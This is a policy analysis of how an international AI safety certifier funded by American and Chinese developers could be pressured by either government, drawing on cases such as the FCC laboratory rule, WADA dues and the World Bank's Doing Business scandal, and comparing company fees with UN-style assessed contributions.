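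In May 2025 the FCC voted to stop recognising laboratories and certification bodies controlled by the Chinese state or by companies on several US lists, including the 1260H List. A 10 percent stake held by any of these owners is enough to disqualify a laboratory. When the rule took effect in September, the FCC began proceedings to withdraw recognition from seven laboratories. They could still test devices and charge for the work, but manufacturers could no longer use the results to get American approval.

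If a US agency adopted the FCC's rule for AI, a certifier with eight equal shareholders would fail, because Alibaba would own 12.5 percent. Even an association without owners might fail, because the rule also covers bodies that a listed company controls or directs in other ways. The certifier would need to show that no Chinese client could decide its budget, staff or results.

Either government could refuse to recognize the international certifier's certificates, but this would have little effect for now because neither country requires them. It would matter if Washington made testing compulsory and accepted results only from an American body. OpenAI and Google would then pay for the American test first and might see no reason to pay for another. Beijing could do the same, and it has long required many ordinary products to carry a safety certificate from a body it designates.

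### Penalising the certifier

US sanctions over the International Criminal Court show how a government can hurt an institution through its staff. In February 2025 Trump authorised sanctions over the court's investigations of Americans and Israelis. By the end of that year the United States had sanctioned eleven of the court's judges and prosecutors, though not the court itself. The chief prosecutor lost his Microsoft email account, and a French judge described losing access to ordinary online services and bank cards, even in Europe.

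The court continued its work, helped by more than 120 member states that must contribute to its budget. A certifier with eight corporate clients would be much more vulnerable. If OFAC sanctioned its director, the four American clients would have to work out whether they could still sign contracts with the certifier, and its bank might close its accounts before they had an answer. If China listed the certifier, it could lose the other half of its income, as the ban on TechInsights suggests.

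The Pentagon could also order its contractors not to do business with the certifier, as it did with Anthropic. Google and OpenAI would then have to choose between the certificate and their military contracts. A court might overturn the order, as one did for Anthropic, but the certifier might run out of money first.

Governments can also block an institution's funding before it collects any money. In April 2025 a committee of the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, approved a plan to charge large ships for greenhouse gas emissions above set limits. Many expected the resulting fund to collect at least $10 billion a year. The United States threatened the plan's supporters with visa restrictions, extra port fees and sanctions on officials. On 17 October member states voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year.

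The comparison has limits, because shipowners would have had to pay, while the certifier's clients would choose to pay. An administration that opposes globalist regulation has less reason to attack a voluntary fee. If other governments began requiring the certificate, that would make it valuable, but it would also increase the risk, since American companies would then have to pay a foreign body to sell abroad.

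### Ordering companies to pay, or bargaining with the fee

A government might also want its companies to keep paying. Beijing could tell all four Chinese clients to stay with the certifier, and to pay early, so that China kept a say in how the world tests AI. The certifier would have no trouble collecting the money, but would need to know whether the payments could influence its results.

A government that controls whether companies pay can use that control as a bargaining tool. Even with no complaint about the certifier, Beijing could withhold $50 million a year until Washington eased a chip restriction. The certifier could do nothing to end such a dispute. Either side could use the end of the trade truce in January as a deadline.

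Washington has already demanded money for permission to trade. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold in China in return for export licences. If the certifier needed a US licence to test Chinese models and faced the same condition on its Chinese fees, it would owe Washington $7.5 million a year. Its Chinese clients would be indirectly paying the US Treasury, which Beijing would be unlikely to accept.

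### Whether market access would restrain the governments

Supporters of a shared certifier can reply that governments tolerate joint payment when stopping it would shut their own companies out of a market. After the US listed Huawei in 2019, for example, the Wi-Fi Alliance, an American industry group that certifies wireless devices, restricted Huawei's participation. The group restored Huawei's membership within weeks, and American and Chinese companies kept paying it dues. The threat of commercial losses also led BIS to relax its rules on standards work, and China to open its audit files to American inspectors.

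In each of these cases, companies could show officials what they stood to lose, and they had no good substitute at home. A phone maker can't sell phones worldwide with a private version of Wi-Fi, and Alibaba couldn't easily replace American investors.

The argument failed for Nvidia's chips. Chinese developers needed computing power, but Beijing was willing to slow them down to build up its own chip industry. It also failed in June, when Washington stopped Anthropic from offering its newest models to foreign customers over a security concern. The FCC estimated that about three-quarters of electronics are tested in China, but it went ahead with its laboratory rule because manufacturers could move their tests elsewhere. In the shipping dispute, few American ships would have paid the charge, so Washington could oppose it at little cost to its own shipowners.

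The AI certifier looks more like these failures than like Wi-Fi. Both governments treat advanced models as a national security matter, and the US already has its own testing programme. Since no major market requires the certificate, a company that left would save the $12.5 million fee and lose little. It would lose more if large customers refused to buy uncertified models. If Alibaba earned $500 million a year from such customers, leaving would cost it forty times the fee, and it could use that loss to argue to Beijing that it should stay.

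Even then, market access gives a government a reason to protect only its own companies. Washington would lose little if its sanctions kept Moonshot out of foreign markets, and some officials would welcome that. The certifier therefore needs something other than commercial interest to protect it when Washington acts against its Chinese clients or Beijing acts against its American ones.

### Signs that a government is directing payments

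One missed payment means little, because a company may be short of cash or unhappy with its test results. Four missed payments from competitors in the same country are much harder to explain. Suppose each Chinese client has a 5 percent chance of missing a quarterly payment for its own reasons, and these reasons are unrelated. The chance that all four miss the same payment is:

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00000625, or about 1 in 160,000

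A result this unlikely suggests a shared cause, but it doesn't have to be a government. All four might use a bank that has stopped sending money to Geneva, or they might all object to a price rise. The certifier should check ordinary explanations before it accuses anyone.

| What the certifier notices | Ordinary explanation to rule out |
|---|---|
| Competitors from one country stop paying in the same week | A shared bank, a new tax procedure or a price rise |
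| They give nearly identical reasons | They use the same law firm or trade association |
| They still pay other foreign testing and software companies | They think the certificate is poor value |
| They stop just before a summit, or just after new sanctions | Their budget year ends at the same time |
| A client gives up a certificate that its customers require | It plans to leave that market |
| All four pay early, or offer to pay more than they owe | The certifier offers a discount for early payment |

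Several of these signs together would be strong evidence of government direction. The most useful sign is probably a client acting against its own commercial interest, because companies rarely do this voluntarily. Clients may also tell the certifier privately what happened, and its contracts could require them to report any government instruction about payment or testing unless the law forbids it.

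Even then, the certifier may not learn whether a government influenced a firm's decision. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the British institute. The White House's request became public about two weeks later. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this later episode as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. The timing alone doesn't show whether the first refusal was Anthropic's own decision or an early result of government pressure.

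### If four clients stop paying in one quarter

Suppose each of the eight clients pays the certifier $3.125 million a quarter, and the certifier spends the full $25 million. Of this, $9 million pays for costs that don't depend on the number of clients, such as management, buildings and secure computers. The other $16 million pays for testing, at $2 million per client. These figures are assumptions that any certifier could replace with its own.

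Now all four Chinese clients stop paying on the first day of a quarter. Income falls to $12.5 million at once, but costs fall more slowly, because the certifier has to give notice to staff and computing suppliers. If it saves nothing in the first quarter, half of the unneeded testing costs in the second and all of them from the third, its accounts look like this:

| $ million | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Year |
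|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 50 |
| Costs | 25 | 21 | 17 | 17 | 80 |
| Shortfall | 12.5 | 8.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 30 |

The certifier needs $30 million in reserve to get through the year without borrowing or raising fees. A 10 percent surcharge on all eight clients would raise $10 million a year, enough to build the reserve in three years. A founding grant could provide it sooner. The certifier should hold the money in Swiss francs at more than one bank, so that a problem with dollar payments doesn't cut off the reserve too.

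After that year, the smaller certifier would still cost $68 million a year to run, so the four remaining clients would have to pay $17 million each, 36 percent more than before. They might refuse to pay more for a certificate that no longer covered their Chinese competitors.

If the four American clients left instead, the table would be the same, but the certifier would be in greater danger. It would lose the strongest models, and some of its American testers might leave too. Its remaining income would all come from Chinese companies, so US officials could more easily describe it as Chinese-controlled. If the clients had left because OFAC sanctioned the certifier, American staff and suppliers would have to stop work immediately. If fees rose with clients' revenue, the American companies would probably provide well over half the certifier's income, and the shortfall would exceed $30 million.

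Annual payment in advance would give the certifier more time. Suppose all eight clients pay for the year in January and the Chinese clients leave at the end of March. Their contracts could let the certifier keep their share of the fixed costs for the rest of the year and refund only the unused testing money. The certifier would return $24 million and keep $13.5 million, reducing its shortfall for the rest of the year from $25.5 million to $12 million. This works only if both groups of clients accept the same terms before either government has a reason to intervene.

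## Judging whether a firm's fee buys influence for its government

A company's fee can give its home government influence over the certifier even if the government owns no part of the company. Studies of international bodies have found that powerful states often get favourable treatment, sometimes because staff anticipate what those states want. Most of this research concerns states that fund or own the body, so it is weaker evidence about company fees. Charging every client the same fee and giving none of them a vote would reduce the risk, but a government could still threaten to make its companies leave.

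### When a fee acts for a state

A firm's fee buys influence for its government when the government can decide whether the firm pays and the certifier changes its conduct as a result. Suppose Alibaba threatens, on its own initiative, to leave unless its model passes. If the certifier gives in, it has failed as a tester, but the fee has not bought Beijing any influence. If Beijing instead orders Alibaba to stop paying and the certifier still refuses the certificate, Beijing has controlled the fee but gained no influence from it.

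If the certifier's director softens a finding because she expects Beijing to pull the Chinese clients out, their fees have bought China influence, even if no one made a threat and no official ever contacted her. The same applies to the US if she expects Washington to pull the American clients out.

Both governments can already stop their companies' payments, so the main uncertainty is whether the certifier would change its conduct. A government could try to bring that about in several ways:

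| Route | How Beijing might use it | How Washington might use it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to withdraw | Hint that all four Chinese clients will leave if Zhipu's model fails | Hint that all four American clients will leave if DeepSeek's model passes |
| Votes tied to payment | Encourage Chinese companies to pay more and so gain votes on the standard | Encourage American companies to do the same |
| Seconded staff | Ask an engineer on loan from Alibaba to report on other companies' tests | Ask an engineer on loan from Google to do so |
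| Subsidised fees | Have a city government repay Moonshot's fee, on conditions | Let defence contractors charge the fee to the Pentagon, on conditions |
| State ownership | Use a state fund's shares in a developer to decide whether it pays | Use a federal shareholding in the same way |

### What studies of funding and influence have found

Political scientists have often studied this kind of influence at the World Bank, which lends to developing countries and has the United States as its largest shareholder. Clark and Dolan (2020), in *Pleasing the Principal*, examined the reforms that the Bank required in return for budget loans between 2005 and October 2018. They compared these reforms with the borrowers' votes in the UN General Assembly. When a country voted with the United States more than it usually did, the Bank required fewer reforms from it, in fewer and less demanding policy areas.

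Clark and Dolan then checked whether borrowers were trading votes for American help. If they were, countries with a temporary seat on the UN Security Council should get easier loans, because the United States wants their votes. They found no such effect at the Bank, and no evidence in their interviews that US officials intervened to change conditions. They conclude that the Bank's staff designed loans to suit the United States, either deliberately or because they shared its outlook. Americans made up about a quarter of the staff between 2006 and 2015, while Indians, the next largest nationality, made up 6 percent.

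The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, may work differently. Clark and Dolan cite research by Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, who found that the IMF attached 30 percent fewer conditions to its loans to temporary members of the UN Security Council. The three researchers explained this as a trade of favours.

How much influence the US has over World Bank lending also seems to depend on who is president. Fleck and Kilby, in *World Bank Independence* (revised 2005), studied lending to 110 countries between 1968 and 2002 and found significant US influence that varied across presidential administrations. A certifier that worked well under one president might therefore come under much more pressure from the next.

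These studies can't separate the effect of money from the rest of American power. The United States has the most votes at the World Bank, the Bank is in Washington, and an American has traditionally led it. The link with UN votes could also arise because a new government moves closer to the United States and carries out economic reforms at the same time, leaving the Bank with fewer reforms to ask for.

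Malik and Stone studied company influence more directly in *Corporate Influence in World Bank Lending*. Their research team coded reports, published between 1994 and 2013, on 4,206 Bank projects. They compared how much of each loan the Bank paid out with how well the project had performed. When large multinational companies worked on a project as contractors, the Bank tended to pay out more than the results justified, and its staff tended to rate the project too highly. This held only for companies based in the United States or Japan, two of the Bank's most influential members.

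In Malik and Stone's explanation, an American contractor complains to a congressional office, which passes the complaint to the Treasury. The Treasury raises it with the Bank through the American representative on its board, and the project's manager finds it easier to comply than to argue. Here the company uses its government to influence the Bank, whereas the worry about the certifier is that a government would use its companies to influence the certifier. The contractors were also receiving money from the Bank, not paying it fees. But the study suggests that staff may treat a company more gently when a powerful government supports it, and the certifier's staff could face this pressure from either country.

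The best evidence on company fees comes from pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit on particulates when about 59 percent did. In a two-year experiment with several hundred factories, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues assigned some auditors at random, paid them a fixed amount from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely than those chosen and paid by factories to report falsely that a factory complied.

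The Gujarat experiment shows that the way companies pay a tester can change its results, but it involved no foreign government. None of these studies covers the certifier's situation, in which companies pay a tester and a rival government may control the payment.

### How the World Bank raised China's ranking

The World Bank used to publish *Doing Business*, an annual ranking of countries by how easy they made it to run a company. In 2017 its staff changed China's scores while the Bank was asking member countries, including China, for more capital. The Bank later hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) is based on about 80,000 documents and interviews with more than three dozen current and former employees.

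China had ranked 78th the year before. From May 2017 senior Chinese officials repeatedly told the Bank's leaders that the ranking did not reflect the country's reforms. In October a draft put China at 85th, because similar countries had improved faster. Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked for a recalculation that included Hong Kong, which would have raised China to 70th. The chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, rejected this as politically unworkable and asked the team to try only the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's scores. That would have raised other countries too.

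The ranking's managers then looked for individual scores they could plausibly change. They altered three, which put China back at 78th. The Bank published the report on 31 October. Georgieva thanked a senior colleague for doing his "bit for multilateralism", which he understood to mean avoiding China's anger during the capital negotiations.

This case appears to meet both conditions in the definition. Beijing could decide how much capital to contribute, and the Bank changed its results while it was worried about that decision. But Machen and colleagues did not accuse the Chinese officials of improper conduct, since governments often complained about their rankings. They also found no proof that Kim had ordered a false result, though they thought his aides were probably trying to give him what he wanted.

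CCAS's *CHINA-WORLD BANK* reports that Georgieva rejected the findings about her. The IMF, which she led by then, kept her on. The World Bank cancelled *Doing Business* the day after the investigators submitted their report. The bank's members had agreed in 2018 to pay in $13 billion of new capital.

The money at stake was state capital, which also brings votes, so the Bank had more reason to please China than a certifier would have to please one client. But the investigation also covered payments more like fees. Saudi Arabia was buying advice from the Bank, some of it on improving the country's *Doing Business* results. Staff later changed Saudi data so that the country would overtake Jordan as the year's top reformer. Machen and colleagues concluded that the change was probably partly a reward for Saudi Arabia's role at the Bank, including these contracts. They warned that selling such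 advice could look like selling better rankings.

This gives the certifier a strong reason not to sell advice to the companies it tests. US export rules already give it a reason to leave advice out of its reports.

### What Washington's unpaid anti-doping dues achieved

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) writes the rules on drugs in sport and checks that national agencies follow them. Governments and the Olympic movement each pay half its budget. In January 2021, 23 Chinese swimmers tested positive for a banned heart drug, trimetazidine. China's anti-doping agency decided they had eaten contaminated food and did not punish them. WADA accepted the decision, and some of the swimmers competed at the Tokyo Olympics that year. Congressional leaders later blamed undue Chinese influence, according to ESPN's *Congress enters China doping clash between U.S., WADA*.

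China had recently given WADA money beyond its required dues. Pells reports extra payments of $993,000 in 2018 and $992,000 in 2019 in *Chinese generosity in lead-up to cleared doping tests reflects its growing influence*. In *Testimony of Travis T. Tygart* (2024), the head of the US Anti-Doping Agency told a House subcommittee that China had also set aside $500,000 for WADA's investigations department, which later failed to investigate the swimmers. But he acknowledged that no evidence of a deal had surfaced.

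Other governments besides China also offered more than they owed. SwimSwam reports that India pledged an extra $1 million, Saudi Arabia $500,000 and Egypt $100,000. WADA commissioned a Swiss prosecutor, Eric Cottier, to review its handling of the case. His *Investigation report in relation to 28 positive tests for Trimetazidine* (2024) found no bias towards China and judged WADA's decision not to appeal reasonable, although the Chinese agency had broken some rules. Tygart had objected that WADA chose both the reviewer and his questions. The payments could have influenced WADA, but nobody has shown that they did.

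The US government openly tried to use its dues to change WADA's conduct. It withheld them under both Joe Biden and Donald Trump, and by November 2026 it owed $11.4 million for three years, according to Mile A Minute's *WADA's 2027 budget rises to $56.3 million* (2026). A spending law signed in February sets aside $3.7 million for the dues but withholds the money until outside experts have audited the agency. WADA's president, Witold Bańka, rejected the audit demand because he considers existing audits sufficient and does not accept conditions on dues, according to the Associated Press' *At Olympics, anti-doping watchdog WADA rejects audit demand*.

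So far the pressure has reduced Washington's influence. A country that doesn't pay cannot sit on WADA's main decision-making bodies, and the United States lost its seat on the executive committee in January 2025. In September 2026 the committee unanimously stopped host countries' anti-doping agencies from choosing which athletes to test at the Olympics. The White House had lobbied against the change, which will apply at the 2028 Games in Los Angeles, according to Xinhua's *WADA tightens Olympic anti-doping rules despite US opposition* (2026).

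Paying had not guaranteed influence either. Rahul Gupta, who became the White House drug-policy director in November 2021, told the Senate Commerce Committee that the United States had no seat on the executive committee when he arrived. The United States was the largest government contributor at the time.

WADA could hold out because Washington pays only a small part of its budget. The American dues for 2024 were $3.625 million out of $57.5 million, while China paid $778,000, according to the NZ Herald:

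$3.625 million ÷ $57.5 million ≈ 6.3 percent

WADA could lose more, because the Olympic movement matches what governments pay. If the movement withheld the same amount, the total loss would be about 12.6 percent of WADA's budget, almost exactly the share one client supplies in the worked example. The missing money has already done some damage. *WADA President Says Doping-Free Sport Does Not Exist* (Carveth, 2026) reports that WADA's risk committee now considers finances the agency's biggest risk and that some research funding has been cut. The board still approved an 8.5 percent larger budget for 2027.

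A certifier could probably survive the loss of one client in the same way, but resisting a government that controlled four clients and half the certifier's income would be much harder. WADA also has more than 180 contributing governments, and athletes can't leave its system and still compete in the Olympics, whereas the certifier's clients can leave whenever their contracts end.

Under the rule on seats, companies lose their vote when they stop paying, so a government that orders them to stop also takes away their vote. That might discourage the order, but it could also leave the certifier with a board from only one of the two countries, a risk it should consider before copying the rule. WADA's leaders have been urging other governments to persuade Washington to return.

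### Why Lenovo had to defend its vote

Chinese companies don't always vote together, but the public may punish one that votes against a Chinese rival. In 2016 the members of 3GPP, the industry body that writes mobile network standards, had to choose how 5G phones would correct errors in the signal. The American company Qualcomm led support for a method called LDPC, and the Chinese company Huawei led support for another called Polar.

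TechNode (2018) describes two votes. In the first, on the channel that carries users' data, the Chinese computer maker Lenovo voted for LDPC, which won. Most Chinese manufacturers preferred a combination of LDPC and Polar, and only Huawei voted for Polar alone. In the second, in November 2016, Lenovo supported Polar for the channel that carries control signals, and Polar won.

Few people outside the industry noticed until May 2018, when a post about the first vote spread online in China. The United States had just banned exports of components to ZTE, another Chinese equipment maker, and many users accused Lenovo of disloyalty. Lenovo's founder, Liu Chuanzhi, published a letter defending the company's patriotism. Huawei's founder told Liu he had no complaint about the vote.

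Lenovo vice-president Huang Ying argued that votes on 5G standards are mainly technical and concern companies' interests, according to *global 5G standards*, a summary of the debate. Lenovo had also cited LDPC's greater maturity as a reason to support it. Some Chinese media agreed that companies could vote in their own interests, and the state-run China Daily reprinted a comment saying so under the headline *Normal for firms to vote for technical standards they consider in own interests* (2018).

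Lenovo's first vote is evidence against treating every Chinese company as an arm of the state. The second is less reassuring, because Liu wrote in his letter that Lenovo had considered China's overall industrial cooperation when it chose Polar, even though it had done little technical work on that method. He may have exaggerated this to calm his critics, but if he was accurate, national loyalty influenced a technical vote without any known order from Beijing.

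Lenovo's vote had nothing to do with how much it paid, so we can learn little about fees from the case. It does suggest a problem with letting clients vote on the certifier's standard. If DeepSeek supported a test that Google had proposed, and the test later failed a Chinese model, DeepSeek could face the same anger. An American company that backed a Chinese proposal could expect criticism from Congress. Secret ballots would protect companies from public anger, but a government could still ask its own companies how they had voted. Letting independent experts decide, with companies only commenting, would be safer.

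### Whether the largest payers win the top job

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, earns most of its income from fees for international patents and trademarks, so it offers a rough test of whether company fees buy a country the top job. In 2019 Chinese applicants filed about 59,000 international patent applications and American applicants about 58,000, the two highest totals of any country. If fees bought the post, a Chinese or American candidate should have had the advantage when it became vacant in 2020.

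The two main contenders were Wang Binying of China, a senior WIPO official, and Daren Tang, who ran Singapore's intellectual property office. Applicants from Singapore filed less than 1 percent of international patent applications. Tang won by 55 votes to 28 in a committee of 83 member states on 4 March 2020, according to WIPO (2020). The United States and many other Western countries had supported him, and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo had said Washington was following the vote "very, very closely", Malay Mail (2020) reported.

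The result is evidence against the idea that fees directly buy the post of director general. Companies pay WIPO, but each state on the committee has one vote, so China's filings gave it no extra votes. American applicants filed the most international patent applications every year from 1978 until 2018, yet the two directors general before Tang came from Sudan and Australia, though an American held the post until 1997.

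One election isn't enough to rule out less direct influence. Washington got the result it wanted, but it could have used its diplomatic influence even if American companies had paid nothing. The top job is also only one measure of influence, and a country that loses it may still affect lower-level decisions.

Chinese local governments helped companies pay for patent applications, including international ones, until the national patent office began phasing out the subsidies in 2021. The subsidies increased China's share of applications without giving it control of WIPO. A subsidy would be riskier at a certifier with only eight clients, because a government that pays a company's fee can stop the payment without ordering the company to withhold it.

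### State shares and party committees

The state has a formal presence in many private Chinese companies. China's company law requires companies to support Communist Party organisations, and party rules call for one in any workplace with at least three party members. The party committee in a state-owned company must discuss major decisions before the board makes them. Committees in private companies usually have less formal power, though executives may listen to them.

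The state can also own shares. City investment funds put money into Zhipu in 2025. In 2023 a fund linked to China's internet regulator reportedly bought 1 percent of an Alibaba subsidiary. Such small holdings, often called golden shares, can carry a board seat or a veto.

The US government has also begun to acquire stakes and veto rights in companies. In June 2025 it obtained a golden share in U.S. Steel that lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters. In August 2025 it agreed to take about 10 percent of the chip maker Intel, without a board seat, and promised to vote with the board on most matters. In 2026 it discussed taking equity stakes in AI companies.

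The size of a government's stake in a firm is a poor guide to whether the firm's fee buys influence for that government. If the US government bought 10 percent of OpenAI on the terms of its Intel stake, it could not use those shares to block a $12.5 million fee, but it could block the fee with a 1 percent stake that carried a veto over foreign contracts. The same would be true of a Chinese state fund's shares in Zhipu. The certifier should ask every client to disclose any shares, board seats or special votes that a government holds, and any party organisation that reviews its foreign contracts.

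Owning shares in a firm adds only a little to a government's power to stop the firm's payments, since it can already do that by law or private pressure. Shares may matter more as a motive. A government that owned part of OpenAI or Zhipu would profit when customers trusted that company's models, so it would have a financial as well as a political reason to want the certifier to pass them.

### Whether flat fees without votes would solve the problem

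Supporters of fee funding can reply that the certifier could charge every client the same amount and give none of them a vote. A government could then gain nothing by having its companies pay more, and no company would have to explain a vote as Lenovo did. The certifier should also refuse extra donations for particular work, such as China's $500,000 for anti-doping investigations. Such money may harm the certifier's work as well as its reputation. *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations* (Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg, 2023) found that projects performed worse when donors restricted how the money could be used.

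The threat to withdraw would remain. Suppose the director is about to refuse Zhipu a certificate, and she sees a 10 percent chance that Beijing will respond by making all four Chinese clients leave. The expected cost of an honest decision is:

0.10 × $50 million = $5 million

Suppose that if the certifier wrongly passes the model and someone exposes this, the certificate becomes worthless and all eight clients leave, at a cost of $100 million. With a 5 percent chance of exposure, the expected cost of cheating is $5 million, the same as the cost of honesty. If exposure is less likely, the certifier does better financially by cheating. The same calculation applies if Washington threatens to withdraw the American clients because a Chinese model is about to pass.

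The certifier could make exposure more likely by having an outside team repeat a random sample of its tests. World Bank evaluators already review every project manager's final report and, according to Malik and Stone, disagree with the project's rating about 20 percent of the time, usually because they consider it too generous. But the review has to happen quickly, because a director who expects to leave before anyone checks has little to fear from it. The Bank published China's altered ranking in 2017, and both Kim and Georgieva had left by the time the investigators reported in 2021.

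Keeping the people who collect the fees away from draft results would also help. Kim's aides could press for a better ranking because they learned of the fall to 85th before publication. Machen and colleagues recommended that the ranking team share nothing with outsiders until the report was final. The certifier's director could negotiate contracts while a separate panel decided on certificates, and she would learn the result only when the client did.

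The panel's members would need protection too. Some *Doing Business* staff worked on short contracts and feared that if they objected, the Bank would not renew their contracts and they could lose the right to live in the United States. The certifier could give each panel member one long, non-renewable term and end it early only for serious cause. Engineers on loan from clients should not sit on the panel or test other companies' models, because they depend on their employers for their next job.

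These rules would make the certifier less likely to give in to a threat, but it would still get half its income from each country's companies. To limit each country's share to 30 percent, the founders would need $40 million a year from elsewhere. Mistral and the other developers outside the two countries couldn't pay that much, so most of it would have to come from foundations or other governments.

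## Choosing between company fees and contributions assessed on states

Assessed contributions could bring in that $40 million from other governments. Many developing countries would probably insist on assessed contributions if the certifier were an intergovernmental body, because they defend the same system at the United Nations. The main weakness is that the United States, which would owe the most, pays the UN late and began leaving dozens of international bodies in 2026. A mixture looks more workable, with states paying for the standard and the permanent staff, and companies paying for their own tests.

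### How the UN divides its bill

Many international bodies start from the UN's own formula, called the scale of assessments. The UN General Assembly revises it every three years. It adopted the current version, *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024), by 157 votes to 5, with 2 abstentions. The UN's Committee on Contributions, a group of experts, works out each state's share in five steps:

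1. It takes the state's gross national income, which is everything its residents earn in a year, and converts it into dollars. It uses one average over three years and another over six.
2. If the state is not rich, it subtracts one-eighth of the state's foreign debt, as though the state were repaying the debt over eight years.
3. If income per head is below the world average, it gives the state a discount of 80 percent of the gap. States above the average make up the difference.
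4. It applies the limits that the UN General Assembly has set. No state pays less than 0.001 percent of the budget or more than 22 percent, and none of the least developed countries pays more than 0.01 percent. The other states cover what the ceilings leave unpaid.
5. It averages the three-year and six-year results.

Take an invented country with 190 million people, a national income of $1,000 billion and a foreign debt of $400 billion. The debt adjustment removes $50 billion, which leaves $950 billion, or $5,000 a head. If the world average is $12,500, the country is 60 percent below it and gets a discount of 48 percent:

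0.80 × 60% = 48%

$950 billion × 0.52 = $494 billion

The formula therefore counts only about half of the country's income. China used to get this discount too, but its income per head is now close to the world average, so it gets little or no reduction. The Japan Times (2024) reported that China's share rose by 4.75 percentage points in 2025 to 20.004 percent, while Japan's fell to 6.93 percent.

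The United States pays 22 percent, and would pay more without the ceiling because it earns about a quarter of the world's income. The ceiling was 25 percent until 2000, when the General Assembly lowered it after Congress made a reduction one of its conditions for paying off American arrears. Withholding money has therefore worked for the United States before.

### The $100 million budget under each system

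In the worked example so far, eight clients each pay $12.5 million. The certifier could instead charge per model, since a company that submits several models creates more work. Suppose it tests 22 models a year: 12 from its American clients, eight from its Chinese clients and two from developers elsewhere, such as Mistral. Each test would then cost about $4.5 million.

| Who pays, in $ million | UN scale, all 193 states | Equal fees on eight clients | Equal fees on 22 models |
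|---|---|---|---|
| United States or its companies | 22.0 | 50.0 | 54.5 |
| China or its companies | 20.0 | 50.0 | 36.4 |
| Everyone else | 58.0 | 0 | 9.1 |

Under the UN scale, countries that develop few or no frontier models would pay more than half the bill. They would expect to help write the standard, and if each country had one vote, as in the General Assembly, they could easily outvote the United States and China together. The smallest states would pay $1,000 a year and the United States $22 million for the same vote. A US administration that already objects to global AI governance would probably refuse those terms.

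The developers would pay nothing under this system. Algeria, whose share of the UN scale is 0.087 percent, would owe $87,000 a year to help test the products of companies like Google. Its government could fairly ask why Google shouldn't pay. But Algerians will use these models and could suffer from a dangerous one, and the $87,000 would entitle their government to a say in what counts as safe.

If fees were charged per model, Algeria would pay nothing and could not claim a vote as a payer. American companies would supply more than half the money, so Congress might expect the certifier to follow American testing practice. Beijing could object that a 36 percent share should not leave its companies in a permanent minority. Charging eight clients equal fees avoids that argument, but only because the founders happened to choose four clients from each country. Per-model fees also give developers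 a reason to submit fewer models.

Another option is to keep assessments but change the formula. *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024), which reviews the finances of 20 international bodies, recommends charging members according to how much they benefit. The International Maritime Organization, for example, charges states by the tonnage of their merchant fleets. An AI certifier could charge states by the number of models their companies submit. That would be fairer to Algeria, but the US Treasury would owe $54.5 million, with no 22 percent ceiling to limit its share.

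Under the UN scale, the other members also pay more if a large member stays out. The United States never joined the Convention on Biological Diversity, so the other parties cover its share. Algeria's share, for example, rises from 0.087 to 0.113 percent in the convention's contribution table for 2025 and 2026. If the United States stayed out of the certifier, China's share would rise to about 25.6 percent before the ceiling reduced it to 22. China would then owe $22 million and the other members $78 million, about a third more than those members would owe if the United States joined. Governments that joined to gain a say might leave if their bills rose this much.

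### Which states have defended assessed contributions

No government has publicly said how it wants to fund an international AI certifier. The nearest evidence is what governments say about the UN's budget. In May 2026 the General Assembly's budget committee debated the UN's cash shortage, and the UN's *Amid Record High Arrears, UN Struggling to Survive as Organization* summarises the speeches.

Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China (G77), a bloc of more than 130 developing countries. It complained that one member accounted for a disproportionate share of the unpaid dues "despite having the capacity to pay", which plainly meant the United States. China's delegate said the group wanted to protect the assessed-contribution system and the principle that states pay according to their means. He added that "payments must not be made with strings attached".

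Poorer states have good reasons to support the UN's system of assessed contributions. They pay very little under it, and a member that pays 0.001 percent of the budget can vote on all of it. If voluntary money replaced assessments, donors would choose what to fund, and the General Assembly would have less to decide.

Support for assessments goes well beyond the G77. The European Union's delegate told the committee that paying them "is not optional". Singapore, speaking for the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, said that members able to pay must do so consistently. India complained again in October about the level of unpaid dues, according to The New Indian Express's *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026* (2026). But these governments were all discussing existing debts to an organisation they already belong to. Japan, for example, might demand that Washington pay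 its UN dues and still prefer that OpenAI pay for its own tests.

States have also objected directly to company money, most clearly in health. In 2016 the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) agreed that contributions from private companies could not fund its work on norms and standards. They worried that a drug or food company would pay for guidelines that affected its own products. The same concern would arise if an AI developer paid to have a safety standard written.

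The closest official statement about AI came from the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, rather than a government. He said in July 2026 that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He was talking about who makes decisions, not who pays, but the two are hard to separate when eight companies supply the whole budget.

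In practice, nearly three quarters of the UN's funding comes from voluntary contributions rather than assessments, according to Human Rights Watch (2026), and donors increasingly restrict these contributions to particular activities. The governments that defend assessments in the budget committee have allowed this, partly because voluntary money pays for work they would not vote to fund themselves.

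### How China and the UN fund their AI bodies

China's new AI organisation gives a better idea of what Beijing would accept. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The founders include Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia. At least five more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The United States has not joined.

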